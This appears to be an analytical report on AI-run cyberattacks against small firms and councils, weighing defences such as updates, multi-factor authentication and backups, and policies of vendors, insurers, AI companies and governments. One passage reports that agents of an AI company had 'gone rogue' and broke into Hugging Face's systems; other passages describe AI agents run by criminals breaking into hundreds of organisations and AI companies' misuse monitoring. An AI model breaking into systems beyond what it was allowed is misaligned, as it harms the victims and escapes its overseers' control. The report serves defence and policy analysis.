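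Security companies mostly see attacks on their own clients, or those they happen to find online. S-RM, which helps organisations respond to attacks, dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). AI may have made it easier to start a gang, but old gangs may also have split up, or S-RM may have taken on more clients. A ten-person firm that wipes its one server and carries on is unlikely to hire a company like S-RM, so the attack would probably be missing from these figures.

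Reliance on attackers' mistakes probably skews the documented cases most. Fagerland found panels that operators had failed to lock, Gambit read Aur0ra's chats on an exposed server, and OALABS worked from records an attacker had left on a server. In JadePuffer's case, Clark mentions text somebody had planted for the intruder to find, which suggests that the first server was a decoy. Careful criminals make fewer of these mistakes. Fagerland notes that most of the AI control panels he found required a login, and he saw inside only the ones that didn't.

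This could skew the comparison between weak and hardened targets, because people who leave their own servers open are probably less skilled on average, and less skilled attackers tend to go after easier victims. The documented cases could therefore be mostly attacks on weak systems even if skilled groups were using AI just as much against hardened ones. Fagerland saw no sign of state-backed attackers on the open panels, but he assumes that such groups know how to secure their panels.

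Some of the bias also works in the other direction, causing small victims to be undercounted. They are less likely to notice a break-in, and journalists have more reason to name Deere than a regional bicycle shop. Fagerland's data avoids some of this problem because it comes from the attackers' side and includes victims whether or not they noticed the break-in, though such lists cover only careless attackers.

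### Whether the attacks needed AI

None of these sources identifies which attacks would not have happened without AI, because the records show only what the attackers did with AI. Investigators would also need to know what the attackers would otherwise have done.

Some of these attacks might well have happened even without AI. Criminals used ordinary software to scan the internet for known weaknesses long before language models existed, and WannaCry spread without AI. JadePuffer's victim had left old weaknesses exposed to the internet, so another intruder might eventually have found them.

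The intruder whom OALABS studied is a more likely example of an attacker who needed AI. This person could give the AI only vague instructions and probably could not have broken into 14 companies alone. But low-skilled criminals had other options, such as buying access or joining a ransomware group, so without AI this person might have committed different crimes, or fewer.

A rough cost estimate suggests that some of the break-ins in the online shop campaign might have happened without AI. Suppose that each break-in was worth $439, the average price of access to a network in 2026, and that a human expert's time costs $100 an hour. The expert could spend about 4.4 hours on each success before losing money, which is 22 minutes per site if one attempt in 12 succeeds. Ordinary scanning software can check a site for simple weaknesses in that time. But a person would have had little reason to spend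 hours of trial and error on one shop, as the agents did.

That reasoning suggests a good part of the campaign was volume uplift, in the form of attacks that were not worth a skilled person's time. But this depends on how much a break-in is worth. If access to a busy shop's payment system were worth $10,000, a person could justify spending more than eight hours on each site, and the shortage of skilled attackers would better explain why nobody had done this before.

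Following the same attackers over time would provide better evidence. When an AI company bans an account, investigators who can still watch the operator's servers could compare the number of break-ins before and after the ban. A sharp fall would suggest that the attacks depended on the model, although an operator who switched to another model within a day would make the comparison unreliable. Security companies could also keep an identical set of weak decoy servers online for several years and count the intrusions, whatever tools the intruders used. This would show whether weak systems were being attacked more often, but not whether AI or some other change in crime was responsible.

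## Protective measures within reach of small organisations

JadePuffer's AI agent attacked neglected servers using only known methods, for which remedies already existed. Fixing a known flaw stops an agent from exploiting it just as it stops a person, however fast the agent works. Ordinary security measures should therefore still stop many AI-run attacks, although they do less against flaws that have no fix yet.

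The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, grew out of government specialists' investigations of attacks on several large organisations. According to NCSC, the specialists judged that a capable attacker was behind each attack, but that the techniques were "not cutting-edge" and that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks. The five are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the designers considered many other controls but kept the list short because every addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for organisations.

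### What Cyber Essentials achieves

The best-known evidence for the scheme comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. The UK government has since put the figure at 92 per cent and said it could "now prove" that the scheme works. NCSC repeats the 92 per cent figure without explaining how it was calculated.

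Neither figure is proof that the controls prevent claims, because organisations choose whether to get certified and careful ones may be more likely to do so. Suppose a group of uncertified firms makes 100 claims and an equally large group of certified firms makes 20. If the certified firms were careful enough that they would have made only 50 claims without the controls, the controls prevented 30 of those 50, a reduction of 60 per cent. The controls would have had no effect only if the certified firms were already just a fifth as likely to claim as the uncertified ones. That is a lot to attribute to carefulness, so the controls probably prevent claims, but perhaps not 80 per cent of them.

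Organisations also get certified for reasons other than caution. In Pye Tait's survey, 35 per cent of users said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. Most users thought they would have introduced the controls even without the scheme. If they are right, that weakens the case for getting the certificate, though not for introducing the controls.

A study by Such and colleagues (2015), which Pye Tait also cites, analysed 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of them. Because the study examined flaws instead of organisations, its result does not depend on how careful particular firms were. But it did not record attacks on real firms, and it is more than ten years old.

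Better evidence may come from the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same organisations for several years and is designed to link their security practices to later incidents. Researchers can then compare a firm's incidents before and after it adopts a control. However, the survey covers only medium and large businesses and high-income charities, so it would not include a 20-person firm.

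Certification costs small firms (10 to 49 employees) an average of £4,741 and micro businesses (fewer than 10) £1,894, according to survey answers. These figures include the cost of putting the controls in place. DSIT found that only 25 per cent of small firms and 14 per cent of micro businesses had heard of the scheme.

### Automatic updates and fewer exposed devices

Updates prevent break-ins through known flaws, and such break-ins often lead to ransomware or data theft. On an ordinary laptop, automatic updates are free and cause only an occasional restart or fault. Faults matter more to a firm with old or unusual software. In a survey by the software company Chainguard, 59 per cent of smaller companies named the difficulty of testing updates as a barrier, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*.

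Choosing updates one by one is no longer realistic for a firm without security staff. *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in October 2026 and another 1,093 in November. Reviewing the October fixes at one minute each would take more than 23 hours. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so a firm that lets its computers install every update automatically has far less to do.

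Automatic updates work only if the manufacturer supplies them. Murphy and Stone describe a flaw from 2014 in widely used encryption software. The software's developers had a simple fix, but customers whose firewalls or industrial equipment contained the software waited weeks for the manufacturers to pass the fix on. Some customers never received it because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

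A firm can avoid attacks through devices it doesn't need on the internet, such as an old router or a box that lets staff connect from home, by disconnecting them. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon as linking 38 per cent of attacks on small organisations to compromised credentials and 29 per cent to unpatched flaws in devices at the edge of the network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, adds that these devices typically lack software that would detect an intruder.

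Removing a device also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered, because attackers can no longer reach it over the internet. This matters because fixing one flaw can draw attention to others. Murphy and Stone cite a Microsoft file-sharing product that attackers broke into days after a patch, through a similar flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The evidence for removal is mostly this kind of reasoning, not a comparison of claims. Removal might take an IT contractor a few hours and cause some inconvenience for staff who work from home.

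Websites need the same attention. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that website management software accounted for a third of the flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Many of these flaws were in WordPress add-ons, which a contractor may have installed years ago and forgotten.

### Multi-factor authentication and payment checks

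Multi-factor authentication mainly prevents attacks that use stolen passwords, including mailbox hijacking and some ransomware. Many services include it at no extra charge, so the main requirement is time to set up each employee and help those who lose their phones.

According to BriefGlance's *Rapid7 Report*, missing or lax multi-factor authentication was the way in for 43.9 per cent of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 investigated. This makes it an obvious weakness to fix, but fixing it would not have prevented all of those incidents, because some intruders would have found another way in. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many similar firms lacked the protection and had no incident.

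Kutscher reports that deceptive phone calls started 11 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, while email phishing had fallen to 6 per cent. Some callers get past two-factor authentication by persuading a company's IT help desk to give them access. In a 20-person firm the help desk may be one outside contractor, who should ring the employee back on a known number before resetting a login.

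Limiting administrator rights also helps after a password theft. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of incidents in which intruders gained extra privileges did not involve exploiting a flaw. Giving staff only the access they need might have stopped some of those intruders, whereas updates would not have.

None of these measures stops an employee from paying a convincing fake invoice, so a firm also needs to check new payment details through a second channel. Before paying into a new bank account, the bookkeeper calls the supplier on a number already on file, not one from the email. If each call takes ten minutes and suppliers change their details 20 times a year, this adds just over three hours of work a year.

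Phoning a supplier to confirm a payment request takes little effort, and fraudulent transfers accounted for about a third of the average loss at the insurer Coalition, so the check needs to stop only a small share of them to be worthwhile. It should also work against AI-generated voices, because a criminal who can imitate a supplier's director still won't receive a call made to the supplier's own number. This reasoning is based on how the fraud works, because the insurers' figures don't compare firms that make such calls with firms that don't. Cyber Essentials does not require payment checks.

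### Offline backups

Backups let a firm hit by ransomware restore its data without paying the ransom. They do not prevent the break-in or stop criminals from publishing the data they have copied. A small firm may need little more than two external drives, used in turn and unplugged between backups, and a few hours to practise restoring from them.

Unplugging the backup drive matters because, according to Kutscher, ransomware groups now systematically target backups and have deleted copies from cloud storage. He recommends keeping backups separate from the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. An unplugged drive meets both requirements and costs very little, but someone has to remember to update it.

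The evidence for how much backups help is weaker than their reputation suggests. The Cyber Readiness Institute says that 69 per cent of small organisations facing a ransom demand refused to pay because they had reliable backups. Verizon reported the refusals, but the institute may have added the explanation. Victims can also refuse because the data isn't worth the price or because they doubt the criminals would return it.

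Careless AI-run attacks are another reason to keep backups. If JadePuffer's victim had kept a recent backup offline, it would still have had to rebuild its servers but would not have lost everything.

### Managed services

CISA recommends that firms move their email and files from neglected office servers to cloud services, which they can do for the price of a subscription. Murphy and Stone say that cloud providers fix flaws faster than organisations that run the software themselves. The drawback is the risk of relying on a shared supplier, as seen in the Salesloft Drift case.

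According to Pye Tait, a director of Kirbys Solicitors, a Yorkshire law firm with between 10 and 49 employees, heard about Cyber Essentials at a free webinar and worked through it with the firm's outside IT specialist. The firm uses cloud email, a separate message-filtering service, and multi-factor authentication for remote work. It no longer emails unencrypted bank details. Pye Tait gives no figures on attacks before and after, so the case is stronger evidence that a small firm can adopt these measures than that they prevent attacks.

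Many small firms depend heavily on such specialists. DSIT found that 39 per cent had sought security advice from an outside consultant or provider, and the head of one small business said that the IT provider had the final say. A firm that relies on a provider should at least agree in writing who installs updates and who tests the backups, since each side may otherwise assume that the other does it.

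### Whether today's good practice is fast enough

In June 2026, security experts told Axios that companies do not need the most advanced AI to defend against AI-powered attacks. In their view, AI mostly makes existing problems worse, so many companies can protect themselves adequately by focusing on the basics. Murphy and Stone, however, argue that attackers will exploit flaws so soon after disclosure that matching today's best defenders will not be enough.

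Published figures on how quickly flaws are exploited seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Garrity measures the time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long a flaw takes to enter CISA's catalogue. Google's figure, reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, is the time between a patch's release and the first exploitation.

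| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to first known exploitation (median) | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Disclosure to CISA's catalogue (median) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Patch to first exploitation (average) | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |

Patching can still help when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and another 46 days after, the average is −7 days, but a firm that updates within a month still fixes the second flaw in time.

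Organisations take longer to update than most of these intervals. Verizon found that the median time to fully fix flaws in CISA's catalogue was 43 days. The credit rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Neither figure is specific to small firms. A firm whose laptops update themselves may be much faster than the median, while a firm with a forgotten server may be much slower.

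*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) gives a more alarming figure: across 1,293 firms, 86 to 97 per cent of open serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. But this excludes flaws that firms have already fixed, so a firm that fixed 99 flaws in a day and forgot one would, three months later, have only old flaws in its backlog.

Garrity's data allows a rough estimate of the benefit of faster updating. It covers 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited 23 per cent of them on or before the day of publication, and roughly 200, or about 40 per cent, within 31 days.

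| Firm updates after | Flaws that attackers had already exploited |
|---|---|
| 1 day | about 23% |
| 31 days | about 40% |
| 80 days | 50% |

For a firm that follows the common two-week standard, the share is between 23 and 40 per cent. Updating within a day would reduce it by at most 17 percentage points, and no update schedule could address the remaining 23 per cent. On these figures, the experts are right that basic measures still provide much of the protection.

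The speed-up is also less certain than the fall in the median from 120 to 80 days suggests. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45 per cent in six months, which would lower the median if it made the exploited flaws newer on average. Attackers exploited about as many flaws within a month of publication as they did in 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has so far been "real but modest".

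But this data ends in June and counts every flaw equally, even though attackers may use some flaws against far more victims than others. In late August, one operator's AI agents, running on a cheap open model, began exploiting flaws that had become public four days earlier. They broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z that cites the security company GreyNoise. A school could have followed a two-week policy perfectly and still been a victim.

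Flaws may not stay secret until the patch arrives. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. Garrity notes that CISA's guidance for American agencies now calls for fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

Murphy and Stone therefore look right about the direction, though the experts' advice is still the best place for a small firm to start. For standard software, both positions lead to automatic updates, which can install patches sooner than a two-week standard requires, without extra work. Old servers and devices that nobody can update quickly are more difficult, and removing them or switching to a managed service is safer than trying to patch them faster.

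### AI-based defence

Some AI tools for defenders search a company's own code for flaws. Others list its devices and software, or look for suspicious activity on its network. Axios reported that the company Aisle, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in a widely used program, while Mythos Preview found one. That suggests a company can search its code without the most advanced model, though a 20-person firm usually has no code of its own to search.

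Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An employee who reads alerts the next morning will be too late to prevent the handover, but software that isolates a laptop automatically might act in time. Even so, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, so checking alerts once a day would be an improvement for many victims.

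A small firm would struggle to run such a tool alone. If its computers log 10,000 events a day and the tool wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, somebody has to look into ten false alarms every day. Several security companies sell a managed service that does this for many customers at once. The firm still has to pay an ongoing fee, connect all its systems and give the provider permission to act at night.

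There is little evidence yet that AI defence tools reduce small firms' losses. Only 22 per cent of the 1,300 security leaders in Chainguard's survey rated their tools as very effective, and organisations with a security leader are better placed than most to use them. Axios reports that high costs and changing access rules make it practically impossible for small and medium-sized companies to rely on the most advanced American models. Until somebody compares insurance claims from similar firms with and without AI monitoring, a small firm has better reasons to spend its first few thousand pounds on other measures.

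### How a 20-person firm might spend £2,000

A hypothetical wholesaler has 20 employees and an outside IT contractor who charges £60 an hour. Its email is with a large cloud provider that also offers file storage, but it keeps its files on an old office server, which staff reach from home through an ageing remote-access device. It can spend £2,000 this year.

At the rates that Coalition and Chubb report for small firms, the wholesaler can expect to lose an average of roughly £700 to £1,000 a year, though in most years it will lose nothing. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) puts the average cost of a British business's worst breach at £3,550, excluding breaches that cost nothing. GRC Solutions, which sells compliance services, cites an average of £195,000 for a significant incident.

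The £2,000 would pay for itself by preventing severe attacks alone only if it lowered the yearly chance of a £195,000 loss by about one percentage point. That would be a large reduction, since only 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of small firms claim for a loss of any size in a year. The owner may still want to spend the money, because a loss that large could close the firm and AI may make one more likely. But it makes sense to start with the cheapest measures.

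The costs in the table are invented. The last column combines Coalition's average losses by type of claim with the two percentages that the Cyber Readiness Institute quotes from Verizon. It gives a rough upper limit on the share of losses that each measure could affect, and the shares overlap.

| Measure | First-year cost | Share of average loss it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Phone checks before paying into a new account | £0 | 33% |
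| Multi-factor authentication, with security keys for three people | £480 | 39% |
| Automatic updates on laptops and the website | £180 | 14%, together with the next measure |
| Moving files to the cloud and removing the server and remote-access device | £720 | 14%, together with the previous measure |
| Two offline backup drives and a restore test | £460 | 47%, by making recovery cheaper |

The phone checks come first because they need only staff time and address a third of the average loss. Multi-factor authentication comes next, starting with email, because about half of the transfer frauds in Coalition's data began with a hijacked mailbox. The security keys go to the bookkeeper, the owner and the contractor because their accounts can move money or change other users' access.

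Removing the server and the remote-access device is the most expensive measure and addresses a smaller share of past losses. It is still worth doing because the firm is least able to update these systems within days, and the August campaign showed how little time there may be. The backups limit the damage if the other measures fail. Together the measures cost £1,840, which leaves £160 for a second restore test later in the year.

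The wholesaler does without AI monitoring for now and seeks certification only if a customer asks for it. A customer may ask, since certified organisations in Pye Tait's survey said a third of their new contracts had required it. By then the wholesaler would have done much of the work needed for certification. Smaller organisations that get certified can also qualify for free insurance of up to £25,000, which would cover most ordinary breaches but only about an eighth of a £195,000 loss.

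## What vendors, insurers, AI companies and governments can do

A small firm that thinks carefully about security may still spend too little on it, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose a measure costs the firm £500 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. If a breach would cost the firm £10,000, the measure saves it an average of £200 a year, so the firm is better off without it. If the breach would also cost its customers and suppliers £30,000, the total saving averages £800 a year, which is more than the measure costs.

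The firm buys the measure if: reduction in chance × its own loss > cost

The measure is worthwhile overall if: reduction in chance × (its own loss + other people's losses) > cost

Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. In this example, a subsidy of just over £300 or a cheaper measure would change the firm's decision.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) describes how such costs spread through a community because hospitals need water, utilities need city governments, and small businesses need childcare. Some victims also cannot pay for the harm they cause. CivAI's *Before the AI Cybercrime Wave* gives the examples of school districts, medical practices and religious organisations, which a ransom or legal fees alone could ruin. An organisation with £50,000 in the bank cannot lose much more than that, so it has little financial reason to guard against a breach that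 would do £500,000 of harm.

Small organisations would struggle to defend themselves even if a breach harmed nobody else, because skilled security staff are scarce and expensive. A security specialist on £60,000 a year costs a 20-person firm £3,000 per employee and a 1,000-person firm £60. Fifty 20-person firms sharing one specialist would also pay £60 per employee, but somebody has to organise the sharing.

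Some weaknesses are beyond customers' control. In May 2026, an attack on the learning platform Canvas disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 schools, colleges and universities, according to Cleaveland. The attack exploited a flaw in the software, which the vendor could fix for every institution.

Protecting one firm may just send the attacker to its neighbour. This is a concern when a gang can manage only 50 attacks a month. It matters less when an attempt costs $4, as in the online shop campaign, because the attacker can afford to try the neighbour whether or not the first firm is protected.

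### Software and device vendors

Vendors choose the default settings, which most customers never change. If an email provider with 10,000 business customers leaves multi-factor authentication optional, and customers adopt it at the 47 per cent rate that DSIT found among British businesses, 4,700 of them will have it. If the provider turns it on for everyone and one customer in ten turns it off, 9,000 will have it.

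Google did something similar in 2021, when it switched on a second login step for more than 150 million people. It later reported a 50 per cent fall in compromised accounts among them. Google picked accounts that were ready for the change, and most belonged to individuals, so a business might see a different result. But these users did not volunteer, so this evidence is better in that respect than the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials, where careful firms may have been more likely to seek certification.

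The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes security duties on companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Their products must have secure default settings and, where appropriate, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. In most cases the manufacturer must supply those updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

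The duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether they reduce break-ins.

The law will also be slow to reach the worst-defended systems. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from most of it unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, though the reporting duty still applies. A firm that bought a remote-access device in 2022 may keep using it for years without the new protections.

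Manufacturers object mainly to the cost, which is hardest on small companies, and they may pass it on to customers. While lawmakers were drafting the act, some security experts warned that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would attract spies and criminals.

A government can also influence vendors as a customer. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes minimum security requirements for all software that the US government or its contractors buy. These would take effect six months after officials finalised them. A vendor that improves its product for the government will probably sell the improved version to its other customers too. The requirements would do little to improve software that no government buys, such as a booking system for hair salons.

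### Insurers

An insurer pays for its customers' breaches, so it has a reason to prevent them. It can refuse cover to firms that lack certain protections, or charge them more. It can also warn customers when it finds a flaw, as Chubb does after scanning their systems.

Insurers sometimes enforce their conditions in court. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication.

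How much an insurer can sensibly spend on prevention depends on the expected loss. At Coalition, this was about $932 a year for a firm with less than $25 million in revenue. Halving that loss would save $466, which pays for less than five hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. For a firm with more than $100 million in revenue, the same calculation gives about 77 hours. Automated scanning is cheap enough for small customers, but it mostly detects problems in internet-facing systems. It can find an old remote-access device more easily than it can check whether the bookkeeper's email account uses two-factor authentication.

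There is little evidence that any of this works. Coalition credits its own help for part of the fall in average losses, but it did not compare similar firms with and without that help. An insurer could quite easily run a fair test. It would send prompt warnings to a random half of the customers with a less urgent type of flaw, send the rest the usual periodic report, and then compare the two groups' claims.

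Insurers cannot influence many small firms because those firms have no policy. In the British government's 2024 survey, 43 per cent of businesses said they had some cover for cyber risks, usually as part of a broader policy. Stricter conditions could leave more firms uninsured, and the firms that fail them are the ones most in need of help. Insurers that impose such conditions may also lose customers to less demanding rivals, particularly while competition is pushing premiums down.

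Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm they don't cover. They paid nothing for the interruption at Canvas, for example. Insurance therefore corrects only part of the externality.

### Misuse monitoring and account bans

AI companies can monitor how people use their models and ban those who use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic does this. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts it had banned, but their study doesn't show how many break-ins the bans prevented.

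In the online shop campaign, the agents broke into about 100 companies in roughly 20 days, or five a day. If a ban had ended the campaign after a week, about 65 of those companies would have escaped. But the operator was also using DeepSeek, so a ban by Anthropic alone might only have slowed the campaign.

AI companies can tell each other about threats, which makes it harder for a customer banned by one company to start again at another. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, says that all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not members. Meserole also says that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share.

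Monitoring also hinders defenders, because investigating an attack can look much like carrying one out. Stricter safeguards will stop more criminals but also turn away more people with a good reason to ask.

### Early access for defenders

Several AI companies try to help defenders by giving them powerful models early or with fewer restrictions. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers general models for common defensive work and specialised models for more sensitive tasks, which require separate approval.

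Few small organisations take part directly. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme in September, including cybersecurity companies and law enforcement. By comparison, Britain alone has about 1.4 million businesses of the kind DSIT surveys. Access can also be unstable. Axios reports that in June the Trump administration shut off access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let the company restore it for a limited group the government had approved. A council with one IT employee can't base its defences on a tool that may be unavailable for weeks.

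Small organisations will probably get most of the benefit through their suppliers. A software maker with early access to a model can find a flaw and fix it for every customer, and a security provider can use the model to watch many networks. OpenAI lists more than 35 products and services from partners that use its Daybreak models, but describes them as for "the enterprise". That usually means large companies, so a ten-person firm would depend on its IT contractor buying one of these products or services.

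By a rough estimate, a head start can be long enough to help. If a vendor takes 30 days to find and fix a flaw, and a customer takes 43 days to install the fix (the median Verizon found for known exploited flaws), the whole process takes 73 days. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. A customer on this timetable would therefore be safe from that flaw before attackers had an equally capable open model, but one that never installs updates would not benefit.

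The timetable assumes that vendors can keep up with the flaws that AI models find. Luta Security, which advises on handling vulnerabilities, says that AI now reports flaws far faster than people can check and fix them, and that the volunteers who maintain open-source software are overwhelmed. CSIS is more optimistic about AI-based defence as a whole, but acknowledges that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilots.

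### The dispute over open-weight models

Restricting access to a model does little to stop criminals who can download a similar one. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned this into a political dispute, amid reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

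Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement published by the company that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk" of cyber and biological attacks than closed ones, because safeguards are hard to apply and developers lose control of the models after release. But he opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that the tests would have to be global to work.

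Forlini gives a stronger version of this position, reporting that Amodei and others have said governments may need to restrict how people distribute and use open models. The two accounts are compatible if a model that fails a mandatory test cannot be released, but Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen to a model that fails.

Supporters of open models cite an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July it discovered that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which required submitting large amounts of real attack data. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which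 also kept the stolen credentials in the data from leaving the company.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, concluded from the case that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Hugging Face, however, said that its own experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

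The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which had gone rogue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). The case shows that an open model can help a defender, but not how criminals use open models. The August campaign against 395 organisations is better evidence of criminal use, since its operator used a cheap open model.

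Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and would use tests to settle the question. His doubt seems justified for poorly defended organisations, because few of them have anyone who could run GLM-5.2 during an attack. Their security providers might be able to, though, and would lose a useful tool if governments restricted open models.

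In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the security concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

If AI companies checked and approved investigators before an emergency, safeguards would block fewer defenders during one. Daybreak does this for some organisations. Advance approval would weaken the argument that defenders need open models because closed ones refuse to help, but it would not settle what to do about open models.

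### What governments have done

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs CISA to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, along with operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, but it rules out using these provisions to require licences for new models. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

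The order offers no specific help to ordinary small businesses such as wholesalers or cafés, and everything in it depends on money that Congress has made available. It required officials to check whether existing grants could support people developing AI tools that find flaws, but that support would not pay for a clinic to replace its old server.

The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury runs it under the name Gold Eagle, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. If it works, software makers could receive one checked report of a flaw instead of 20 overlapping ones.

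Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. Such priorities are useful only to organisations that have someone to read them. Gold Eagle also needs companies to report the vulnerabilities they find. Shane Barney, a former government security chief quoted in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* (GovCIO Media & Research), considers their participation one of its biggest challenges.

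The British government has tried to reach small firms through large ones. In October 2025 ministers wrote to the chief executives of leading companies, including the 350 largest on the London stock market. They asked the companies to make cyber risk a board responsibility, to join a free NCSC service that warns of possible attacks, and to require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers.

The request about suppliers could have the most effect on small firms, because a customer's demand gives them a commercial reason to act. But it also shifts the cost to the smaller company. Pye Tait found that certification costs a firm with 10 to 49 employees £4,741 on average, which might be worth paying for a £100,000 contract but not for a £5,000 one. A letter also creates no obligation, so its effect depends on how many companies follow it.

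### Shared services and hands-on help

Councils, clinics and small utilities often have no spare staff and no large customer pushing them to improve their security. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) reports that many such bodies in the United States still struggle with basics such as listing their equipment and using multi-factor authentication. Sarah Powazek of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity says in StateScoop's *AI-charged cyber threats are especially tough for small organizations* that small organisations' experience of AI differs greatly from the national debate, which is mostly about export controls and China.

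Some American states run regional centres that monitor networks and help with security free of charge. Arizona has just opened two more at community colleges in the Phoenix area, which are also meant to train future staff. In Indiana, the CyberTrack programme has reached schools, libraries and town governments in most counties.

Cleaveland, who heads the Berkeley centre, argues that free software and AI credits are not enough because small organisations lack the time to use them. She cites a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone. For example, if 20 of 100 utilities would finish alone, about 60 would finish with a coach. If coaching cost a hypothetical $2,000 per utility, each of the 40 extra completions would cost $5,000.

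Utilities that complete a programme may still be breached, and those that accept a coach may be more motivated to begin with. Even so, the finding fits the experience of Kirbys Solicitors, which also had a specialist's help. Cleaveland wants more volunteers from universities and companies, backed by permanent regional centres that could get early access to defensive models. The centres seem more important, because volunteers can help a town set up backups but may not be there when it needs to restore from them.

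CSIS puts more weight on funding and legal pressure. It expects small businesses and utilities to lag because they lack money, urgency and expertise. It wants Congress to require or reward fixing flaws, and to pay for help where needed. A requirement without funding would be hard on a rural water company with equipment that nobody can update. CSIS also proposes a better national record of breaches, which would make it easier to see which of these programmes work.

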